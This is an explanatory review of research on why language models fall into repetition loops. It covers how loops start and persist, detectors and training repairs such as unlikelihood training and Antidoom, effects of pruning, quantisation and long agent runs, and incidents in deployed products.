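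The team counted number loops, in which the same digits repeat for more than 500 tokens, and statement loops, in which the same sentence or group of sentences keeps recurring. Number loops appeared in every type of model, but statement loops were much more common in reasoning models. At a temperature of 0.6, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced statement loops on 45 percent of the problems, while none of the base or ordinary chat models did so on more than 3 percent. This is consistent with the suggestion that loops form from the backtracking and rechecking that models learn in training.

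To find out how statement loops begin, Duan and colleagues grouped the sentences in an output by the network's internal state while generating them. The sequence of groups began to cycle before any wording repeated, which they take as evidence that meaning repeats first. Words such as "But" and "Wait" also became unusually frequent, and the network's attention to earlier uses of them increased. The team concludes that these loops start when the model can't solve the problem but keeps attempting it.

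Once a loop had started, the network attended mostly to the latest text, as *LoopGuard* also reports, and to the first few tokens. The repeats drew a growing share of that attention, which helped sustain the loop. Number loops begin differently, according to Duan and colleagues. A long calculation can legitimately repeat the same digits many times, and the model then fails to leave the pattern.

The early signs make some statement loops predictable. After each sentence, a simple classifier scores how much the network's internal state resembles a loop. The detector keeps a running total,

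S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − r),

where x_i is the latest score and r is the average score in normal text. It raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. Across eight models, it caught 64 to 76 percent of statement loops before the wording repeated, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead.

The detector also raised false alarms on 24 to 34 percent of normal outputs, which would be a serious problem in ordinary use. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it caught 74 percent of loops and wrongly flagged 24 percent of normal outputs. If 50 of 1,000 answers were going to loop, it would correctly flag 37 and wrongly flag 228.

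### Whether larger models loop less

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in the same family loop less. Duan and colleagues found no significant relation between looping and model size, and concluded that limited capacity is not the cause. The two papers' figures agree more than these findings suggest. The table also includes a count from *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), which examined only failed answers to AIME 2025 and looked for reasoning that kept resuming from a step the model had already rejected.

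| Test and type of loop | Models, by size | Loop rates |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, greedy, repeated wording | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, 7B, 32B | 76%, 49%, 37% |
| Failed AIME answers, greedy, repeated reasoning | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, 7B, 14B | 83%, 52%, 44% |
| Failed AIME answers, top-p, repeated reasoning | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, 7B, 14B | 48%, 38%, 28% |
| LoopBench, temperature 0.6, statements | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, 14B, 32B | 45%, 37%, 36% |
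| LoopBench, temperature 0.6, numbers | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, 14B, 32B | 17%, 19%, 14% |
| LoopBench, temperature 0.6, statements | Qwen3 8B, 14B, 32B | 10%, 5%, 4% |
| LoopBench, temperature 0.6, numbers | Qwen3 8B, 14B, 32B | 19%, 22%, 26% |

Loops in words become less common as model size increases within both families, but the trend disappears when models from different families are compared. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model trained with a newer teacher, looped on 15 percent of LoopBench problems, compared with 50 percent for the much larger R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Both groups can therefore be right, because size helps within a family but differences in training can easily outweigh it.

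The decoding settings don't explain the disagreement. Unlike Pipis and colleagues, Duan and colleagues used a mild repetition penalty. But the total loop rate in the R1-Distill-Qwen family fell with model size at all three temperatures they tried, going from 92 to 76 to 67 percent at 0.1. Their own test on AIME is too small to settle the disagreement. It used 30 problems, so one looping answer changes the rate by 3.3 points.

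The number loops in Qwen3 are the real exception, since they become more common as model size increases. Some of them may be correct answers. One of LoopBench's sample problems asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The answer is exactly 9,999, so a correct response ends in 700 zeros. If a model uses one token per digit, the detector would count that response as a number loop. A larger model could therefore score worse because it follows the instructions more faithfully.

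Two of the sample reasoning problems have no solution. The first is to find a path through a four-dimensional grid from a point whose coordinates add up to 0 to one whose coordinates add up to 36, without passing through any point in between whose sum is divisible by 3. Each move changes the sum by 1, so every path must pass through a point with a sum of 3, which is forbidden. In the second, 16 logicians stand in a grid and fail to work out their own numbers for 35 rounds. But each can see the other three numbers in the row and knows that the row adds up to 50, so they should all know their own numbers at once. Such problems have no step towards the requested answer for a model to learn, and a larger model would do better only if it were more likely to detect the flaw. It is unclear how many of the 700 problems have similar flaws.

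A broader detector can also raise the measured rate of looping. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts an answer as looping if it contains more than 20 phrases of self-correction, restarts its list of steps, repeats a step heading, or has more than 10 percent duplicate paragraphs. By this rule, Qwen3-8B looped in 57 percent of its answers to AIME 2025, compared with 3 percent in the test by Duan and colleagues. The looping answers were correct 26 percent of the time, against 16 percent for the others, so many of them can't have been hopelessly stuck. The detector is probably not the only difference between the two tests, but we can't infer much about how often the model fails from rates this far apart.

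Nearly all of these figures describe models released in 2025 or earlier. Among the commercial models on LoopBench, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7 percent of problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3 percent with reasoning switched on, almost always while writing numbers. Comparable rates for the leading models of late 2026 do not seem to be public. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had filled its reasoning with the word "are". Someone replied that this was a known issue but gave no rate.

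Loops may also be harder to escape in larger models. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found that larger GPT-2 and Pythia models needed a higher temperature to escape the same kind of loop. These are older models without reasoning training, so the result may not apply to newer ones. If it does, larger models could have loops that are harder to escape but still loop less often overall, because they have more often learned the next step.

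## What starts a loop, what sustains it, and what successful repairs show

Two models can produce the same amount of looping text even if one often enters loops but soon leaves most of them, while the other rarely enters a loop but never leaves. Many disagreements about what causes loops arise because researchers have studied only how loops start or only why they continue.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, put the two stages into one formula:

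chance of a long loop ≤ R × ρ^ℓ.

If a model can enter a loop only once, the chance that its output counts as looping is at most Rρ^ℓ, where R is the chance that the model enters the loop at all, ρ is the highest chance of staying in it for one more token, and ℓ is the number of further tokens needed before the output counts as looping. If R is 0.2, ρ is 0.99 and ℓ is 100, the limit is 7.3 percent. Halving R lowers the limit to 3.7 percent, but reducing ρ only slightly, to 0.98, lowers it to 2.7 percent. This helps explain why samplers can change loop rates so much even when something else starts the loops. A model that keeps leaving the loop and returning can exceed the limit.

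### Sorting the accounts by stage

More than one explanation can be true of the same loop. A reasoning model may return to an earlier step because it has not learned the next one. Copying heads may then make the repeated text more probable, until top-p sampling discards every other token. Duan and colleagues think sentence-level loops start at impasses and persist because of where the network attends. Chen and Wang describe their work on samplers as complementary to research on how loops start.

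The training text can affect both how a loop starts and what sustains it, since repeated phrases train a model to copy and long passages of rechecking train it to go back over what it has written. The training objective can also affect both, and in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) considered it a primary cause.

| Account | Stage it best explains | Repair it predicts | What researchers found |
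|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rule | Persistence | Keep a way out of the loop open | With a growing penalty added to DRY, 34 of 1,800 outputs looped but none reached the limit (Chen and Wang) |
| Training text | Both | Learn less from repetition | Duplicate word pairs fell from 47 to 10 percent (Li and colleagues) |
| Copying circuits | Persistence | Weaken the circuits | Edits cut loops from 46 to 12 in 384 outputs, and random edits to 33 (Lazaridis and colleagues) |
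| Unlearned step | Entry | Teach the step | A small model stopped looping in mazes where it could learn the hard turn (Pipis and colleagues) |
| Training objective | Both | Penalise repeats in training | Repeated four-word sequences fell from 44 to 6 percent (Welleck and colleagues) |

The main remaining dispute is whether a usable continuation was already among the model's likely next tokens when the loop started. Pipis and colleagues emphasise steps that the model has not learned. Liquid AI adds that training makes some words, such as "Wait", too probable in general, so the model picks them whenever it is uncertain.

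Researchers also differ on whether a loop starts at a single token or builds up over many sentences. Lee and colleagues generated 1,000 texts with an unpruned Llama model. When a text looped, they replaced the first two tokens of the loop with alternatives from the model's top two candidates and let the model continue. The share of looping texts fell from 26.6 to 10.8 percent under greedy decoding and from 5.9 to 0.7 percent under sampling. They changed only texts that had looped, so the rate could not rise, and under sampling, resampling alone would have avoided some loops. The greedy result is therefore better evidence that a small change at the start of a loop is often enough to prevent it.

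It is also unclear whether copying heads help to start loops or only sustain them once there is something to copy.

### Penalising repetition during training

Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced, adds to the standard training objective a penalty on the probability of tokens that have already appeared. The loss at each position is

−log p(correct token) − α Σ log(1 − p(c)),

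where c runs over the earlier tokens, apart from the correct one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In a second phase, the model writes its own continuations, and training penalises any token that belongs to a repeated sequence.

Welleck and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Under greedy decoding, 44.2 percent of its four-word sequences were repeats. The penalty on earlier tokens reduced this to 28.3 percent, and both phases together reduced it to 5.8 percent, compared with 0.6 percent in human text. The model did not get better at predicting the next word of real articles (its accuracy stayed at 39.5 percent), but paid raters preferred its text to the original model's in 82 percent of comparisons.

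The penalty discourages a token without specifying what should replace it. Suppose α is 1 and the only unwanted token has a probability of 0.8. A training step then raises the logit of every other token, even irrelevant ones, by an amount proportional to three times its probability. If the unwanted token has a probability of 0.2, the step lowers the logits of irrelevant tokens instead. The side effect is therefore strongest where a loop is already strong. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises the method for raising irrelevant tokens in this way.

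### Retraining the token where a loop begins

Antidoom, which Liquid AI published in July 2026, trains a model towards specific alternatives. Engineers run the model at low temperature on prompts that tend to cause loops, then find the first token of the first repeat in each looping output. If the output repeats "Wait, let me reconsider", that token is the second "Wait".

That token becomes the rejected choice, and the preferred choices are up to 20 other tokens that the model ranked highly at the same point. Training raises their logits relative to the rejected token's and keeps the logits of the rest of the vocabulary close to their original values. The engineers also limit how often tokens that commonly lead to loops, such as "Wait" and "So", appear among the rejected tokens, because suppressing them too much harms reasoning.

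Liquid AI reports that the loop rate fell from 10.2 to 1.4 percent in an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B model, and from 22.9 to 1.0 percent in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. Test scores rose in both models. Liquid AI attributes the higher scores entirely to fewer loops, because the training pairs contain no new mathematics or code. This is plausible, but the training could also have changed how often the models recheck their work.

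The evidence that overtrained words start loops is weaker. In LFM2.5-2.6B, "the" began 11 percent of loops and "So" began 5 percent. But "the" is one of the most common words in English, so its share alone does not show that training made it too probable. Training for too long also tended to create new loops, so Liquid AI stops training when the preferred tokens outrank the rejected one in 35 percent of examples.

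Others have since used the method on a family of Arabic-centred models. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that it cut the models' average loop rate from 13.8 to 1.2 percent, and that fine-tuning on example answers had introduced the loops.

In August 2026, jiguack reported results for a retrained Qwen3.5-9B in *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The test used 153 mathematics problems that jiguack had not used to make training pairs. With a 32,000-token limit, loops fell from 57.5 to 34.0 percent after retraining, and accuracy rose from 72.5 to 86.9 percent. The retrained model solved 25 problems that the original had missed and failed on three that the original had solved. This is one person's work, and jiguack withdrew earlier figures after finding that 70 of 100 test problems had also supplied training pairs. But the accuracy gain of 14.4 points is more than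 twice the roughly six points by which repeated training runs differed.

Fewer loops did not always mean more correct answers. With an 8,000-token limit, the original model with a repetition penalty looped in 12.4 percent of outputs, compared with 19.6 percent for the retrained model. Yet the retrained model solved 104 problems, seven more than the original model with the penalty.

In 18 of the 153 long runs, the original model solved the problem but kept rechecking its correct answer until it reached the limit. Antidoom takes its preferred tokens from the model's own ranking, so its success suggests that a usable continuation is often available where a loop starts. That need not hold for every problem, as Pipis and colleagues' letter-sorting example showed.

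### Repairing pruned models

Pruning, which removes part of a network to make it smaller, often makes loops more common. Lee and colleagues removed a quarter of the width of Llama-3.1-8B and retrained it to match the original model's probabilities, a method called distillation. Ordinary distillation puts little weight on tokens that the original model gives almost no probability, so the pruned model can leave some probability on them. Lee and colleagues think these stray tokens start loops. They designed one repair for what starts a loop and another for what sustains it. The first, FOCUS, changes the weights to suppress the stray tokens.

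RePAIR is meant to make loops less persistent. It cuts a looping text just before the first repeat, has the unpruned model continue from there, and trains the pruned model to prefer that continuation to its own loop.

In the team's measurements, repetition dominated 7.3 percent of texts after ordinary distillation, 1.7 percent with FOCUS, 2.2 percent with RePAIR and 0.6 percent with both. Average accuracy on standard tests stayed between 60.0 and 61.4 percent, so the main change was that the model looped less. When an AI judge compared texts from ordinary distillation and FOCUS, each method won 40.1 percent of the comparisons.

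The results don't match the two repairs neatly to the two stages. Lee and colleagues repeated a sentence ten times and measured the chance of another copy. FOCUS, the repair intended to prevent entry into a loop, slowed the rise in that chance, and adding RePAIR lowered it further. Lee and colleagues say elsewhere that RePAIR targets early entry, but in this comparison they measured only persistence separately, not entry.

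In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, Jha (2026) tested whether a trained repair works better than retrying. Jha removed three quarters of the experts from three mixture-of-experts models, then repaired the models by adding small corrections to the remaining experts and restoring two experts per layer. The repaired and unrepaired versions both used a repetition penalty and had up to three attempts at each of 130 programming problems. A program cut off any attempt that began to loop.

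| Model | Solved, before and after repair | Finished but wrong | Still looping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornith-1.5-122B | 104, 116 | 16, 8 | 9, 4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 63, 109 | 40, 10 | 26, 9 |
| Laguna-S-2.1 | 36, 57 | 39, 49 | 55, 24 |

Jha set out to fix loops, but in Ornith and Qwen the repair removed more wrong answers than loops. In Laguna it removed 31 loops, but wrong answers rose by ten. Extra attempts alone raised the unrepaired Ornith's total from 89 to 104, more than the repair then added. A test that compares a repair only with a single attempt could therefore overstate the repair's benefit.

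Agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, can also stop looping without learning how to recover. *DeLoop* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3-8B at 250 points where an agent had been repeating an action. After training against loops, the model repeated the action at 6.0 percent of these points, down from 15.6 percent. It chose the recorded action that had broken the loop about as often as before, roughly a fifth of the time, and became more likely to declare the task finished. Actions other than the recorded one may also have helped, but the training mainly suppressed the repeated one.

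### Foreseeing a loop

A program can stop a loop after it begins, but preventing one requires a warning beforehand. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, show that an alarm can score high on AUROC, the usual measure, even if it fires too late to prevent the loop. AUROC is the chance that an alarm ranks a random looping response above a random normal one. A rule that only checks whether a response has hit the length limit scored above 0.998 on all three models they tested, yet it typically fired about 3,000 tokens or more after the loop had begun.

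They instead mark the first token of the loop and count how often the first alarm comes before it. Their alarms are linear classifiers that read the network's internal state at each token. They set each alarm's threshold in advance so that at most 5 percent of normal responses in a separate sample trigger it.

The first alarm came before the loop in 66 percent of cases for Apertus-8B and 59 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, and the median alarm came 172 and 137 tokens ahead, respectively. For Mistral-7B, only 26 percent came early, and the median alarm came 108 tokens after the loop had started. Random alarms would have come early in 25 percent of the loops they caught for Apertus, 34 percent for Llama and 17 percent for Mistral. Simple rules based on repeated words or entropy did little better than random alarms, or did worse.

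These lead times are conservative, because the count starts at the first copy, before a reader could see a repeat. But false alarms are a problem. Apertus looped in 116 of about 3,650 test responses. The classifier warned early of about 76 of these loops and wrongly flagged about 200 normal responses. On prompts from unfamiliar sources, the share of early alarms for Llama fell to 20 percent. The LoopBench predictor raises false alarms even more often.

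The early alarms suggest that some loops build up before the first repeated token. But loops in Apertus and Llama usually begin after a normal response would have ended, so the classifiers may partly be detecting length. In Mistral, the signal rose only after the loop had begun.

Detecting a loop that has already started is easier. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) split a model's reasoning at blank lines and labelled a passage as useless repetition if it meant nearly the same as an earlier one. A linear classifier could recognise these passages from the network's state at the blank line. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it was right 90 to 94 percent of the time under greedy decoding, depending on the test. This shows only that the state contains information about repetition, not that the model uses it, although Xie and colleagues call the models "self-aware".

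They also report that models rarely escape loops on their own, though this depends on temperature. On a set of hard science questions, once sustained repetition began, 96 percent of the later passages were repeats under greedy decoding, compared with 43 percent at a temperature of 0.6.

When the classifier flagged two passages in a row, the program cut the text there and prompted the model to finish. This saved computing time but did not recover missing answers. On the science questions under greedy decoding, the output was 54 percent shorter and accuracy fell slightly, from 45.0 to 42.4 percent. At a temperature of 0.6, the output was 14 percent shorter and accuracy did not change.

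### Why a working repair does not identify the cause

Lowering the probability of repeated text can reduce loops whatever made that text probable, so its success doesn't identify the cause. Similarly, a successful jump start shows that a car's battery was flat, but not whether the battery was old, the alternator had failed or someone had left the lights on overnight.

A successful repair does not by itself identify the main cause of repetition, because several different repairs work. Welleck and colleagues concluded that the training objective was a primary cause because changing it reduced repetition. But Li and colleagues greatly reduced repetition by hiding repeated words, and Chen and Wang ended loops by changing only the sampler.

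A model's behavior after it stops looping is more informative. If it reaches correct answers without having learned anything new, as Liquid AI believes its models did, it already had the ability it needed. If wrong answers or endless self-correction replace the loops, as they partly did in Laguna and Gemma 4, the model probably lacked something else as well. However, Jha's repair restored some of the removed network, so correct answers after it may reflect recovered ability as well as fewer loops.

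### An experiment that would separate the accounts

Researchers could vary the training data, architecture, task difficulty and decoding rule in one experiment. They would train two kinds of network on two versions of the same text collection, one much more repetitive than the other. Both versions would include problems with equally long solutions, some with a step that models can learn from training and some with a step that they can't. Each model would answer the problems under both greedy decoding and pure sampling. Using five random seeds for each of the four combinations of network and text would require 20 training runs.

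Researchers would measure entry by counting the loops that start per thousand tokens of text that is not yet looping. To measure persistence, they would give every model the same repeated text and calculate the chance that the model produces another copy under each decoding rule.

If most loops start because the model hasn't learned a step, they should start most often at the unteachable steps, whichever text the model was trained on. If repetitive training text is enough to cause loops by itself, it should increase them even on easy problems. If networks trained on the same text differ in how long their loops last, that would suggest that architecture affects persistence. Switching off copying heads before any repetition appears would test whether they also help to start loops.

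The causes may also multiply each other's effects, which would not show up in studies of one cause at a time. Looping examples and a hard turn seemed to interact this way in Pipis and colleagues' mazes.

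## Conditions that set off loops: unfamiliar inputs, compressed models and long agent runs

Many loops appear when a model runs under conditions its training did not cover, which researchers call a distribution shift. The input may be unusual, such as a scanned page or a prompt without its expected format. Engineers may have compressed the model by storing its weights less precisely. An agent may be working from a long record of its own failed actions.

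When conditions shift, a model may loop, but it may also produce nonsense or stop early. The best evidence that a shift causes loops comes from comparing loop rates with and without it.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A long run of one repeated token is an extreme case. Yona and colleagues traced the failures it causes to attention sinks. In most language models, many attention heads put much of their weight on the first token of the text, and the model needs this habit to write fluently. Part of the network therefore has to recognise the first token. That token has nothing before it to attend to, so the first attention layer passes on only its own vector, v. After n copies of one token, the layer passes on

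w₁v + w₂v + … + w_n v = v,

because the attention weights add up to 1. The network then treats later copies as if they were the start of the text, and the output drifts into unrelated material. Here the shift ends a repetition instead of starting one. A loop of several different tokens need not have this effect, because their vectors differ.

A more ordinary shift is the absence of the chat template, which normally marks who is speaking and where each turn ends. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, removed the template and gave 16 open models short openings such as "Actually,". They collected 256,000 outputs of up to 4,096 tokens, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They called an output degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred at least five times in a row and the repeats made up at least 5 percent of the text. Overall, 6.8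 percent of outputs were degenerate, with rates of 1.9 percent for DeepSeek's models and 10.3 percent for Qwen's.

About 27 percent of the degenerate outputs from Qwen and from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models, contained polite phrases such as "let me know" or "thank". One GPT-OSS output repeated offers of more help and wishes for a fantastic day. Such phrases usually end a turn, so the model may have finished its reply but failed to produce the token that ends it. That would fit the view that models loop when they have not learned the next step. More than 96 percent of the degenerate passages ran to the token limit once they began, which is consistent with the locking that Chen and Wang found with top-p at 0.9.

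These rates do not show how much of the looping the missing template caused. Measuring that would require the same models' rates with the template in place. Even then the comparison would be uneven, because with the template the models often answered these openings with a short question, which leaves little room for a loop.

Scanned documents allow a better test, because researchers can train a model on similar pages and see whether it loops less. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese to test models that transcribe images of text. They counted a page as looping if the output reached its length limit and contained repeated text. DeepSeek-OCR, a specialist model, looped on 22 percent of pages, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B on 5.7 percent. Some pages contained patterns that the models could copy. In one output, the dots after a chapter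 title in a table of contents continued for line after line.

The team then trained five models in two stages. The first stage used correct transcripts of similar pages, and the second taught the models to prefer good transcripts to bad ones, some of which looped. The table shows the loop rates for four of them.

| Model | Before training | After training on transcripts | After training against bad transcripts |
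|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.0% | 16.1% | 4.0% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.6% | 3.2% | 1.4% |

Unfamiliar pages were probably not the main cause of the loops, since training on correct transcripts did not remove most of them. Only Gemma improved by more than a few pages, and a lighter form of the same training raised its loop rate to 52 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-3B went from looping on three pages to 16, although its transcripts became much more accurate. Training the models to avoid bad outputs reduced loops in every case. Cardoso and colleagues work for Dharma-AI, the company that makes the resulting models.

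Silence and noise cause a similar problem in speech recognition, because there are no words to transcribe. OpenAI's Whisper processes recordings in 30-second windows. By default, the program feeds the text of one window into the next as context, so a phrase invented during a silence can carry over. According to notes in the code, this setting makes repetition loops more likely. The program also measures how far each transcript compresses and, if the text is too repetitive, retries at a higher temperature. The effect of the context setting fits the account based on copying, and the retry fits the one based on the decoding rule.

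### Compressed models

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory and can speed up the model. Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Right On Q*, use a common form of rounding. A weight w becomes a whole-number code q, from which the program recovers an approximate weight ŵ:

q = round(w / s) + z, limited to the range 0 to 2^N − 1

ŵ = s × (q − z)

N is the number of bits, s is the spacing between allowed values, and z is the code that stands for zero. Two bits allow only four values. If these are −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, a weight of 0.035 rounds to 0. Four bits allow 16 values over the same range, so the same weight rounds to 0.04.

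Someone who downloads a 4-bit model and sees it loop may also be using a different sampler or prompt template from the original. Isolating the effect of precision requires running the same model on the same task at several precisions. The 2026 paper *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* did this for two chat models. It counted a response as repetitive if more than 10 percent of its 8-grams, or runs of eight consecutive units of text, were repeats. The table also includes results from Cardoso and colleagues and from Zheng and colleagues. The three papers measure repetition differently, so their figures can't be compared with one another.

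| Model and task | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general requests | 7% | – | 9% | 23% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general requests | 1% | – | 1% | 1% | – |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B after both training stages, scanned pages | 0.2% | 0.2% or 1.8% | 11.1% | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | one answer | – | – | 6.7–11.1% | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B, competition mathematics | 0% | – | – | – | 11.4–54.0% |

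The two 8-bit figures for Nanonets come from different number formats. The Qwen3 figures count only wrong answers that kept repeating a sentence, block or calculation. Their ranges cover models that engineers had retrained with existing methods to recover from the rounding.

Lower precision can increase repetition, but the threshold varies by model. At 3 bits, Llama became much more repetitive, but Qwen2.5-7B did not. Only 4 percent of Llama's 3-bit responses reached the length limit, so most of its repetitive responses were not endless loops.

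Long reasoning suffers most when models are compressed to 2 bits. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) flagged a loop if any sequence of 20 tokens appeared at least four times within 1,024 tokens. On 500 competition mathematics problems at a temperature of 0.6, the 2-bit version of Qwen3-8B looped in 90 percent of its answers and the 2-bit Qwen3-32B in 18 percent. Greedy decoding raised the rates to 95 and 29 percent. The original models solve more than 92 percent of these problems, so they can't loop often on them. In one 4-bit format, both models finished their reasoning at least 99.9 percent of the time.

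To test whether the 2-bit models got stuck because they didn't know what steps to take, Alimaskina and colleagues gave them a short plan for each problem, written by the original model. On tasks where the 2-bit model was unstable but still partly useful, the plan shortened its reasoning by 30 percent on average. On tasks where it had collapsed, the plan did not change the length. Models therefore seem to get stuck partly because they are missing steps, but a badly damaged model gets stuck even with a plan.

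Zheng and colleagues blame exposure bias for the repetition, meaning the mismatch between the text a model sees in training and its own output. In their 2-bit Qwen3-1.7B, before its main retraining, repeated tokens made up 6.7 percent of about the first 4,000 tokens of a response and 21.1 percent of the text beyond about 8,000. They had the 2-bit model write responses, then trained it to match the original model's probabilities at each point in them. After 100 steps of this training, the share of repeated tokens was about 1 percent throughout.

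The finished model made repetitive errors on 2.4 percent of the mathematics problems, compared with at least 11.4 percent for models retrained on fixed responses. The methods also differed in their training data and objectives, so training on the model's own text may not explain the whole gap. But the early rise in repetition along each response is what exposure bias predicts.

Rounding may also make some loops more likely to start. Zheng and colleagues found that the 2-bit model gave some tokens far too much probability and others far too little, most often where it was uncertain. They cite Lotfi and colleagues, who found that quantised models overuse words associated with overthinking when they are uncertain. This fits Liquid AI's view of words such as "Wait".

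Lower precision does not always lead to more loops. Jha found no added loops when an unpruned mixture-of-experts model went from 4 bits to 2, and attributed the loops in that study to pruning. *Low-Bit GDN Recurrent-State Quantization*, also from 2026, rounded the running summary of earlier text that some newer models keep, instead of the weights. In the smaller of two models, 6-bit storage raised the repetition rate from 3.7 to 7.7 percent. Simple 4-bit storage produced no repetition, but the outputs were about an eighth as long and more often lacked a final answer, so a low loop rate can also result from outputs that end too early.

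### Long agent runs

An agent writes an action, such as a search or a command, reads the result and writes the next action. The software usually keeps every action and result in the model's context, so after an action fails, the context contains an error message and an exact copy of the failed action. The network's copying circuits can then repeat that action.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured which has more influence. The study gave six small chat models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) tasks in a simulated office. Each test used one faulty command, such as one missing a required detail. On average, the faulty command's share of the probability among four candidate commands rose from 6 percent before the attempt to 54 percent after the transcript recorded the failure.

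Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral note that acknowledged the command but did not say whether it had worked. This separates the effect of the command's text from the effect of the error message:

copying effect = log p(command after neutral note) − log p(command before attempt)

message effect = log p(command after error message) − log p(command after neutral note)

In the smallest model, the copying effect was 21.7 and the message effect was 2.2, so the error message made the mistake slightly more likely to recur, perhaps because it contained the faulty command again. In a second test, on repairing programs, the error messages slightly discouraged repetition, but the copying effect was much larger. Across the study, the presence of the command's text accounted for 83 percent of the increase. These results strongly support the copying account in small models.

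The size of the effect in real use is less certain. Gumaan made the faulty commands by altering correct ones, so the models were unlikely to write them at first, whereas in a real run the model chose the failed command itself. After the failure, greedy decoding reproduced the faulty command exactly in 19 percent of office tests overall, but the rate was 27 to 43 percent for the three SmolLM2 models and 0 to 3 percent for the other three. The effect was also weaker in larger SmolLM2 models. Gumaan fitted a trend to all six models but warns against extending it to much larger ones, because the size at which the effect would vanish ranges from 20 to 79 billion parameters depending on which model one leaves out.

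The remedies tested also suggest that copying causes the repeats. Telling the model not to repeat failed commands did not help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it restored the context that had led to the mistake. Replacing the command with a short description of what went wrong removed 76 percent of the effect. *Same Error, Different Recovery*, a November 2026 paper, surveyed the software that runs models and passes requests to them and found none that rewrites failed results this way, so developers have to add this remedy themselves.

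Larger models repeat failed actions too. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, published in May 2026, tested Google's Gemini-3-Flash on two sets of questions that required looking up information. When the agent planned one step at a time, it repeated an identical request at least once in 30 to 45 percent of tasks. When it planned further ahead, the rates were 1.9 and 5.9 percent. A single repeat is not a loop, and an agent that plans ahead may have fewer chances to react to a failure. Still, the model's ability alone does not explain the repeats, since the same model was used in both cases.

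Ability does seem to affect whether an agent recovers. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, the median model responded to only 33 percent of error signals. The best models also made mistakes but could usually recover, while weaker ones stayed stuck. This is compatible with Gumaan's result, because a model with no better action available is more likely to copy an earlier one. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) studies recovery separately from the original mistake. It starts from runs in which an agent has already repeated an action three or six times, such as clicking the same button, and checks what the agent does next.

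Some agent loops build up long before the first repeated action. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues (a different team from the one behind LoopBench) studied agents in interactive environments. They estimated each action's entropy from token probabilities and found that it fell below its level in normal runs tens to hundreds of turns before looping began. Their warning system uses a Mann–Whitney U test to check whether recent entropy values tend to rank lower than those from normal runs.

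The team tried two ways of using the warning. Raising the temperature cut the loop rate from 26.7 to 22.9 percent for Klear-8B-SFT and from 13.7 to 8.2 percent for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. Replacing the agent's history with a summary cut the rates to 24.5 and 9.6 percent. Both remedies left most of the loops in place, so the shrinking variety of actions, though a useful warning sign, may be a symptom of an agent that has run out of workable approaches.

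### Incidents in deployed products

In a deployed product, one loop can also slow down other users' requests. Cardoso and colleagues estimated that, on one set of documents, replacing the looping requests with ones of average length would have cut the total running time from 7.3 to 4.2 minutes. Other requests took 15 to 71 percent longer on average while a loop was running, depending on the document set.

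In August 2025, users of Google's Gemini posted outputs in which the model failed to fix a programming problem and then called itself a disgrace dozens of times in a row. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, publicly called it an "infinite looping bug". Google told Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic. The setting resembles the failed repairs in Gumaan's tests, and the self-criticism may have started because the model could not find the next step. But the posted text is equally consistent with the sampler locking in the loop once it had begun. The Cursor forum report about Claude Opus 4.6 contains even less evidence about the cause.

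A case report can show that a loop happened and what the repeated text looked like, but not how common loops are, because people post failures and not normal answers. It is also weak evidence about the cause, because outsiders rarely know the sampler settings, the weight precision or the hidden instructions.

In a similar incident on 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving many users nonsensical answers, some of which repeated one phrase over and over. Because OpenAI had access to its own systems, it could trace the problem to an update that was meant to improve the service but made some of its graphics processors calculate the model's numbers incorrectly.

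## Why post-trained language models keep giving the same few answers

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of mode collapse in which a chat model answers five requests for a joke about coffee with the same pun about getting mugged.

Researchers usually attribute this lack of variety to post-training, because base models, which have learned only to continue general text, tend to give more varied answers. They disagree about which part is responsible: the preferences of the people who rate answers, the training objective, or the way reinforcement learning updates a model's probabilities.

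### How similar the answers are

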